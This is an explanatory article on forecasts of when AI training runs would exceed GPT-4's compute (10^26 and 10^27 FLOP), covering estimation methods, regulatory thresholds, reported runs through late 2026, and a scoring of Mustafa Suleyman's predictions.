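# Forecasts of when AI training runs would surpass GPT-4, and how they fared

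## What is being forecast, and how a forecast can be scored

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. Bigger models that learn from more data need more operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

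Between 2023 and 2025, many people predicted when a single training run would use far more compute than GPT-4's. They included heads of AI companies, users of forecasting platforms, researchers who extrapolated trends, and analysts who tracked chips and data centres. The milestones were 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times GPT-4's training compute, and then 10^27, nearly fifty times. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, but comparing the forecasts with events is hard because companies seldom disclose their training compute and a training run has more than one date.

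### Chips, speed, utilisation and time

An outsider who knows the hardware can work out training compute by multiplying four numbers:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) × utilisation × training time (seconds)

A chip's peak speed is the maximum number of operations it can perform per second, whereas training compute is the total number performed during a run. Nvidia's A100, which OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. In Heim and Koessler's example, one A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. No real run sustains that speed, because chips wait for data from other chips, repeat work and break down. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. *Estimation*, the documentation for the research institute Epoch AI's database of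 AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs.

OpenAI has never published the total training compute for GPT-4, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits both that figure and the hardware, citing competition and safety. The figure in general use comes from a leak. On 10 July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and data centres, sent its subscribers an article by Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, and the numbers spread within a day. Longport (2023), a financial news site, reported that training used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, took 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $63 million. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the SemiAnalysis text, puts utilisation at 32 to 36 per cent and attributes this low figure partly to failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved checkpoints.

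At 312 trillion FLOP per second each, 25,000 chips have a combined peak of 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Running at 32 per cent of that peak for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) gives 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and running at 36 per cent for 100 days gives 2.4 × 10^25. The leaked total is about midway between the two.

Estimates of GPT-4's total training compute have varied less than estimates of the inputs used to calculate it. Eleven months later Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, again gave 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and 90 to 100 days, but with about 20,000 A100s, which implies utilisation of 40 to 44 per cent. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but this is weak confirmation because its estimate also rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and duration. Its documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a class whose 90 per cent confidence band extends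 a factor of 31 in either direction. An error in the figure would most affect forecasts expressed relative to GPT-4, such as "a hundred times GPT-4", and would not affect those that named 10^26 FLOP directly.

When a developer discloses the size of a model and of its training data, Epoch AI prefers to estimate compute from those figures, because this requires no guess about utilisation. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network and about four more on the way back, when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. Compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

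The last resort is to estimate training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits curves of benchmark performance against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses those curves to estimate the compute of models whose developers haven't disclosed it. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the real figure.

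### Which operations count

Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to predict large amounts of text or other data. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then turns the model into a product. In 2024, counting post-training made little difference to the total compute. Heim and Koessler said fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and advised regulators to leave it out. This advice was soon outdated. Epoch AI, in a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

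The usual convention, which Epoch AI follows, defines a model's training compute as the sum of pretraining and post-training. It excludes compute used to generate synthetic training data, train a larger "teacher" model, or train the reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. The European Union's AI Act does count synthetic data, so one model can have two totals. Neither convention is obviously correct, and Epoch AI has asked whether a small model's total should include the training of a larger model that wrote its data. For scoring, the forecast and the outcome need to follow the same convention, and pretraining plus post-training is the one that can be applied to most published estimates.

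### Why 10^26

The 10^26 FLOP threshold is well known because of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The threshold does not mark any special change in a model. Under Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

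The order also covered computing clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. By Patel and Nishball's figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the successor to the A100, reach almost exactly that speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so the two thresholds corresponded to projects of similar scale.

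President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), but the 10^26 threshold remained in use. Kumar and Manning (2025) write in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the US AI Diffusion Framework used it to define "controlled models", and they forecast how many models such thresholds would catch. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called 10^26 a regulatory starting point when it backed California's SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 instead, because the higher threshold can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The EU's AI Act already presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25.

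Thresholds also gave outsiders a reason to keep records. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) cited the American and European rules as motivation for their dataset. Without such records, there would be little to score a forecast against. The second milestone, 10^27, is simply the next power of ten.

### Timing error and size error

A forecast can be wrong about timing or size. Timing error is the number of months between the predicted date and the reported date of the event. A forecast is early if the predicted date is before the event and late if it is after. Size error is the factor by which the forecast exceeded or fell short of the largest reported run at a given date.

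Suppose a forecaster predicts that the largest training run by the end of some year will use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest run by then uses 10^26, and a run of the predicted size follows six months later. The forecast was six months early and four times too large. If compute always grew fourfold a year, a fourfold error in size would always equal a twelve-month error in timing, and one score would cover both. But compute grows in jumps, so the two errors have to be scored separately. Early and late forecasts also have to be recorded separately, because one that is a year early and one that is a year late would have an average error of zero.

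Some forecasts give a year or a probability distribution instead of a single date. A forecast that names only a year is correct if the event happens on any day in that year. Otherwise, its error is the time between the event and the nearer end of the year. For a probability distribution, the median counts as the forecast date.

Small timing errors deserve little weight. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the typical 2.2-fold error in a benchmark-based estimate equals about seven months of growth. When such an estimate is the only evidence that a model passed 10^26, we can't tell whether a forecast that appears to be off by four months was wrong.

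Scoring a forecast also requires a rule for dating the training run. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing and further adjustment that included some additional fine-tuning. The first widely used estimate of the run's compute came from a leak in July 2023, eleven months after training ended. The choice of date also affects projections. If training compute grows fourfold a year from GPT-4's level, it reaches 10^26 FLOP after about thirteen months, which is September 2023 counting from the end of training or April 2024 counting from release.

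Most developers never say when a training run ended. When Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) lacked a date in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, they assumed 60 days between the end of training and publication, but GPT-4's gap was more than three times that. The fairest rule is to score a forecast by whichever event the forecaster named. If the wording is unclear, the release date is the best choice because it is public, though the run itself ended earlier. The date an estimate is published counts only for forecasting questions that resolve on a published estimate.

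### Forecasts about something else

Many predictions that people remember as forecasts of training compute were about dollars, chips or effective compute. Each of these predictions needs two scores, one for the quantity the forecaster named and one for training compute.

Forecasts stated in dollars can be ambiguous because there are several ways to count the cost of a training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, counting energy and the value that the hardware lost during the run. Buying that hardware cost $800 million. The leaked figure of $63 million falls between the two and works out at a little over a dollar per chip-hour. A predicted "billion-dollar training run" could therefore mean a run on hardware with a purchase price close to that of GPT-4's, or a run twenty-five times as expensive as GPT-4's. A scorer has to apply the forecaster's own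 meaning, where it is clear, before working out how many FLOP the money bought.

Chip counts convert to FLOP more directly, though still loosely. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days yields about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation. Patel and Nishball put the 8-bit figure at about 6 × 10^26, at 35 per cent utilisation. Outsiders often do not know even the chip count. For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, Epoch AI could only estimate that the cluster had between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s and ran for between 90 and 165 days. The highest total of chip-days in those ranges is 4.6 times the lowest. Analysts also convert different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, but the date on which a total is reached depends on whether they count chips sold or chips running. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end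 of 2025 but that only 16 million were running, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses ten times the training compute and its methods become ten times as efficient, effective compute rises a hundredfold. A forecast of that hundredfold rise would be correct, but a reader who took it to mean a hundred times as many FLOP would overestimate training compute by a factor of ten. Only the second score measures that reader's error.

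Forecasts for dates still to come as of December 2026 get a provisional score, which records whether the largest reported runs are ahead of or behind the path that the forecast implies. If the forecast date has passed and the event has not happened, the forecast is early by at least the number of months since that date. Scores for settled forecasts can also change, because they rest on estimates that a disclosure may overturn. On 4 December 2026, for example, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. That figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*.

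### Construction, money and choice

A large run may come later or be smaller than forecast for physical or financial reasons, or because of company policy.

A physical constraint is a limit on chips, power, buildings or networking that a company cannot remove immediately with the money it has already committed. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) lists construction times, permits, regulation and power supply. According to Patel and Nishball, in June 2024 no single data-centre building could take a new deployment of about 150 megawatts, which is what 100,000 H100s need, and xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis because it had no better option. Outsiders can recognise a physical constraint when a company has paid for its chips but is still waiting for them or for the electricity to run them.

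A capital constraint is a limit on how much a developer can raise or is willing to spend. Cottier and colleagues expected rising costs to leave only the best-funded organisations at the frontier. Patel and Wong thought the cost of a single run was trivial for firms such as Google and Meta. Both can be right, because a start-up and a company with tens of billions in annual profit face different limits. The signs of a capital constraint are a funding round that falls short, or an order cancelled while chips and sites are still available.

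Allocation is how a company divides its chips among one large training run, experiments and serving users. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, not counting the compute used to serve users. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had acquired more compute since GPT-4 but had mostly used it for smaller models that were cheaper to run. Outsiders can see the effect of allocation when a company's stock of working chips keeps growing but its largest run does not.

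That sign is easier to look for now that single sites are so large. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. At that rate, if Microsoft gave the whole site to one model, the run would pass 10^26 FLOP in about a week and 10^27 in about two months. Companies usually keep secret how they split such capacity, although Anthropic has begun to publish figures on its own split in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether a run was kept small by an allocation decision or by a physical constraint, since a company that is short of chips for its users may well choose a smaller run.

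## What was reported about runs above GPT-4's scale

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model with an estimated training compute clearly above 10^26 FLOP. The highest estimate so far, just under 10^27 FLOP, is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations on 3 September 2026. As of 5 December 2026, public evidence does not establish that any run has passed 10^27 FLOP.

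The table lists the runs that matter most for scoring the forecasts. Every figure comes from Epoch AI or from inputs that Epoch published, so a flaw in Epoch's methods could affect many rows. "High-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative" are Epoch's labels, and "rough" marks a rounded figure.

| Model (developer) | Release | Estimate (FLOP) | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Reported chips and training time | Low-precision |
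| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Hardware details combined with benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and data | High-precision |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, training time and company statements | High-precision |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, or 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 | Benchmark scores for the low figure, hardware for the high range | Low-precision |
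| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate, quoted in a forecasting question | Rough |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 5 × 10^25 | Outside estimate from indirect evidence | Rough |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | just under 10^27 | Outside estimate, quoted in the press | Rough |

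The largest reported training run grew little for almost two years after GPT-4's release. In Epoch's mid-2025 list, Gemini 1.0 Ultra has the highest numerical compute estimate of any 2023 or 2024 model, at only 2.4 times GPT-4's. Grok 3 then raised the record about ninefold. A forecast of 2 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest run in early 2025 would have been four times the highest estimate in January and less than half of it by the end of February.

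The record has grown slowly since Grok 3. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question that opened in September 2025, gives an estimate for Grok 4, then the largest model in Epoch's data. That estimate is less than 10% above the one for Grok 3. GPT-5 was far smaller, apparently because OpenAI focused on post-training instead of another giant pretraining run. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, the record rose 22-fold in 23 months, or about fivefold a year. From Grok 3 to GPT-6 Astra, it roughly doubled in eighteen and a half months, or only about 1.5-fold a year. Even if the Grok 3 estimate is double the true figure, growth fell from about 3.5-fold a year to about 2.4-fold.

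Release dates give only the latest possible date for the first run of each size. Epoch AI's list covers only publicly disclosed models, so it leaves out any large run that a company finished but did not disclose. Epoch put 33 disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and named another 22 that might belong there.

### Methods and their errors

Epoch prefers to estimate training compute from a model's parameter count and the amount of training data. It could do this for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, within about 5 per cent of Epoch's figure. Developers of the larger models in the table have mostly kept their parameter and token counts secret.

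Epoch estimated Grok 3's training compute from xAI's hardware, the training time, and public statements by xAI and Musk. The estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 operations is at least plausible, since a cluster of 100,000 H100s, running in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, would take about 135 days to perform them. That is a long run, but Epoch allows up to 165 days for GPT-4.5. Grok 3 would fall below 10^26 only if the estimate were more than four times too high, so February 2025 is a fairly secure date for that milestone.

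Training costs give less reliable estimates of compute. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From that, Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a ninefold range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. For Mistral Large, it combined a known training cost with the rental prices of the cloud provider Scaleway. If Mistral paid more or less than those prices, it would have bought a different amount of compute.

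Sometimes analysts can estimate a model's compute only by comparing it with another model, so an error in the GPT-4 estimate can spread to other entries. The start-up Inflection said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's figure for GPT-4. Epoch instead entered 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount Inflection had reported for Inflection-2, because the newer model outperformed it.

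Epoch estimated the training compute of Claude Opus 4 through a longer chain of comparisons. It started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller model that it believed had taken 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It supposed that Anthropic might have scaled up that model to make Claude Sonnet 4, and that Opus 4, which is larger than Sonnet 4, had probably taken between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. None of these steps used direct information about how Anthropic trained Opus 4. The published figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP is above the milestone, but on a logarithmic scale, half of the estimated range is below it.

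Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores when the developer discloses nothing. It fits its curves relating scores to compute only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because newer training methods get higher scores from the same compute. It makes a separate estimate from each benchmark and takes the median. The average error is 2.2-fold, but individual estimates can be much further off.

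Epoch tested its method by withholding known models and estimating them from the rest. The 90 per cent interval for the error ran from a factor of 1.1 to 5.0, and five of the seven comparisons Epoch lists were overestimates. The choice of reference models changed the direction of the error for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the test, which was estimated about a third too low when Epoch withheld it alone and a fifth too high when Epoch withheld the whole Llama 3 family.

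The procedure also becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because a new model that scores well due to better methods will look as though it used more compute than it did. For this reason, Epoch declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores. It also declined to do so for OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models, which perform extra computation while answering a question.

### Two figures for GPT-4.5

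The figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 comes from benchmark scores. Epoch's estimated ranges for the number of H100s and the length of the run imply a larger total, between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation. The total falls slightly below 10^26 only with the smallest cluster, the shortest run and utilisation near 30 per cent.

A likely reason for the gap is that GPT-4.5 performed worse than its size would suggest. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, who believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. An analyst who infers compute from scores would underestimate the compute used to train such a model. The low figure also seems inconsistent with Epoch's own list. Its entry for Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5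 with Grok 3 as "next-generation" models of comparable scale, but Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 is seven times higher.

Later evidence also favours a larger run. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. As Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss is better. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) sets these losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

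| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 overtook it after reinforcement learning. Its low loss is consistent with a much larger pretraining run, although better data or methods could explain part of the difference. The compute range estimated from hardware is therefore a better basis for scoring the forecasts, and by that estimate GPT-4.5 was probably a second model above 10^26 FLOP.

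The losses of Anthropic's models show the same weakness in benchmark-based estimates. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. An analyst who looked only at the scores could have wrongly attributed the improvement to a larger pretraining run.

The uncertainty about GPT-4.5 does not change the date of the 10^26 milestone by release date, because xAI released Grok 3 about ten days earlier. It does matter for forecasts about OpenAI. It also matters if runs are dated by the end of training, because OpenAI could have finished training GPT-4.5 before xAI finished training Grok 3.

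### GPT-6 Astra and the 10^27 line

The estimate for GPT-6 Astra appeared in an October 2026 New York Times feature about the arithmetic that data centres perform. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on the feature, gives the total as "nearly an octillion" calculations (an octillion is 10^27) and attributes the estimates behind the newspaper's numbers to Epoch. The post also gives 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, and a fifty-million-fold increase since then. Multiplying the two yields about 9 × 10^26 for Astra.

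It is unclear whether that total includes post-training. Epoch's usual convention does include it, and Parekh describes the number simply as the math needed to train the model. OpenAI credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment in its release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. If the estimate covers pretraining alone, adding the later stages could take Astra's total past 10^27.

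The reported hardware is consistent with a run of this size. OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. His phrase, "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", could be read as 100,000 racks of 72 GPUs each, or 7.2 million GPUs, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

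A Grace Blackwell GPU peaks at roughly 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about two and a half times the speed of an H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them perform about 10^20 FLOP per second. They would reach 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 104 days and 10^27 in 116 days.

A difference of twelve days is too small for outsiders to detect. Huang and Brockman gave the number of chips but not the length of the run. A run of 60 to 180 days at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation would use between 3.9 × 10^26 and 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP. More chips would raise the total, as would 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed. The hardware therefore supports the scale of the estimate but isn't enough to determine whether Astra used more than 10^27 FLOP.

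OpenAI also told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. A model's compute total excludes the compute used to train separate grading models, so OpenAI may have used more than 10^27 operations on the whole project even if Astra's own total stays below that number.

Later models may have surpassed GPT-4's scale. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and in November it had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's own code, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. 机器之心 also reports three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, against 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. These figures show better pretraining, but developers can lower the loss with more compute or with better algorithms, so the losses alone can't establish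 when a training run passed GPT-4's compute.

Forecasts that placed a 10^27 run before September 2026 therefore count as too early, unless a disclosure reveals a larger run. Forecasts with later dates can be scored only provisionally, since questions such as RAND's, which stays open until 1 June 2027, have not yet closed.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Sam McCandlish's statement about Claude's training compute gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. IT之家 reports that some of the 2026 models that used less than 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. backslashN quotes Anthropic as adding that in many cases the models "used considerably less". The 10^26 FLOP limit includes post-training, so a large amount of reinforcement learning on top of a small pretraining run could not explain the outsiders' error.

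The disclosure gives an upper limit for most models but no total for any named one, and a few Claude runs could have exceeded that limit. It also does not directly cover Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. Still, it makes Epoch's central estimate for Opus 4 look high and the lower part of Epoch's range seem more likely, although Anthropic could have trained Opus 4 with more compute than most of its stronger successors. Opus 4 is therefore poor evidence that a third company trained a model above 10^26 in the first half of 2025.

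Anthropic attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms. Claude's pretraining loss stayed near 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, then fell to 0.250 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.243 with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Outsiders who expected such improvements to require much larger runs would have overestimated the compute used.

McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, but acknowledges that the company can't see their data. If that is right, the disclosure is a reason to lower estimates for Claude in particular. It matters less for Grok 3 and GPT-6 Astra, because there is evidence about their hardware.

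McCandlish also said that the lower regulatory threshold Anthropic recommends might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and that publishing the information put the company at a competitive disadvantage. A reputation for efficient training is useful to a company, but a wish to avoid regulation would not explain this disclosure.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, even without limiting the speed of its research. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. A company's total use of compute could therefore keep rising while its largest run stayed the same size.

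### Nesov's revision and the effect of number format

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model size and compute on the forum LessWrong, revised several of them in a reply to backslashN. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the limit McCandlish gave for most 2026 models.

Part of the revision concerns number format. BF16 represents each number with 16 bits, while FP8 uses eight. Most recent Nvidia chips before the Rubin generation can perform about twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16. A FLOP count weights operations in both formats equally, so using FP8 can about double the training compute counted for the same chips over the same time.

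Nesov had assumed FP8 and a cluster equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, but he now thinks BF16 and the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s are more likely. Half as many chips, each performing half as many operations per second, would produce a quarter of the compute, or about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

His revised figures for model size and data give nearly the same total. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller model accounts for roughly half of the fourfold reduction, and the lower ratio of tokens to parameters accounts for the rest.

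Nesov also had to reconcile a smaller model with Anthropic's gross margin on serving users (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving them), which he had used in his earlier estimates. A smaller model should be cheaper to run, so to get the same margin he now assumes that the chips serving users achieve about 40 per cent of their theoretical performance, instead of 60 to 70 per cent.

The new combination fits Anthropic's statement, but other combinations would too. Anthropic could have used FP8 on even fewer chips, or trained a larger model on less data. An upper limit on FLOP can rule out Nesov's old estimate for a particular model without showing which of his assumptions was wrong.

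Nesov thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and that Opus 5 possibly did too. He thinks the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more. As an illustration, he supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP in BF16 and that algorithms introduced later in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. A developer with those algorithms would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.

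He also suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes continue pretraining older models instead of starting again, and he guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further training. If so, its total compute should include the original run as well as the additions, and a series of releases could pass a compute milestone even if no single new run was that large.

Nesov had expected a frontier model in 2027 to have an initial pretraining run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8. He now expects about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16 for Anthropic's next large model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay its next frontier pretraining run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov gives January 2027 as the run's new date.

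The fourfold reduction in FLOP does not necessarily mean a smaller cluster. By Nesov's figures, Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. If Anthropic used them at the same utilisation, the revised run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations in BF16 would take about 10 per cent more chip time than 6 × 10^27 in FP8. On older chips, where FP8 is only twice as fast, it would take half the chip time. The revised run would pass 10^27 FLOP on either chip, but not before 2027.

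## Predictions by the heads of AI companies

Most forecasts by the heads of AI companies were poor, even though they knew how many chips they had ordered and could decide how to use them. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI all expected their companies to produce larger models than they did, or to produce them sooner. The most accurate compute figure came from an Anthropic fundraising document.

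### Suleyman's hundredfold model

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and left Google in 2022 to start Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi. In early September 2023, while promoting a book about AI, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that developers would be training models "1,000x larger than they currently are in the next three years". He said that Inflection, with the compute it had, would train models "100x larger than the current frontier models in the next 18 months".

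"Larger" could refer to parameters or training compute. When the host, Rob Wiblin, later asked about models with 100 times GPT-4's compute, Suleyman answered in terms of training FLOP and did not dispute the GPT-4 baseline. If he meant training compute relative to GPT-4, he forecast an Inflection model of 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP by early March 2025 and models of 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP somewhere in the industry by early September 2026.

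The forecast for Inflection was about 210 times too large. The company trained its next model on 5,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and used about 10^25 FLOP, according to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2*. That would take about a month at 40 per cent utilisation. Inflection-2.5, the company's last model before its founders left, was of similar size.

The rest of the industry also fell short, though by much less. Grok 3 was the largest reported model in March 2025, and a model with 100 times GPT-4's training compute would have needed 4.6 times as much as Grok 3. No reported run had reached that level by December 2026, so the hundredfold forecast was at least 21 months early, even counting models from any company. The thousandfold forecast was about 23 times too high when its three-year period ended. Closing that gap would take a little over two years if compute grew fourfold a year, but nearly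 eight years at the rate of growth between Grok 3 and GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the forecast would be correct if the baseline were GPT-3.5. Suleyman said GPT-4 had taken five times the compute of GPT-3.5. By that ratio, 100 times the compute of GPT-3.5 would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 3 used. But GPT-4 was the frontier model in September 2023, and he said in the same interview that Inflection was already training models bigger than GPT-4.

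Suleyman also disclosed Inflection's hardware, so listeners could have checked the company's forecast immediately. Inflection had 6,000 H100s running and expected to have 22,000 by December. He invited people to work out what the company could train with them by the following summer.

insideHPC's *22,000 GPUs* (2023) gives the planned cluster's peak as 22 exaFLOPS (22 × 10^18 FLOP per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 100-day run would produce 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3.6 times GPT-4's compute. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double that to about seven times. Even if Inflection had devoted the whole cluster to one 8-bit run from the end of December 2023 until the March 2025 deadline, it would have reached only about 31 times GPT-4.

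Inflection neither had nor had announced enough compute for a run of the forecast size. Finishing one in 100 days would have taken about 307,000 H100s, again in 8-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Startup Builds Supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia's H100 Compute GPUs* put the retail price of an H100 at over $30,000. At that price, the chips alone would have cost more than $9 billion, about six times the $1.525 billion Inflection had raised in total.

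The delivery schedule was ambitious too. The cluster had just over 3,500 H100s in late June 2023, according to Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023). Suleyman said the company was adding 1,000 to 2,000 a month, which would have brought the cluster to 14,000 at most by the end of December. Reaching 22,000 would have required at least one much larger delivery.

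Inflection stopped competing a year before the deadline. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees. Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, largely to license its software, according to a Bloomberg report carried by SCMP. Verdict reported that Inflection, now much smaller, then looked for a way to offload some of its computing power. It had more chips than it could use, though far fewer than the forecast required.

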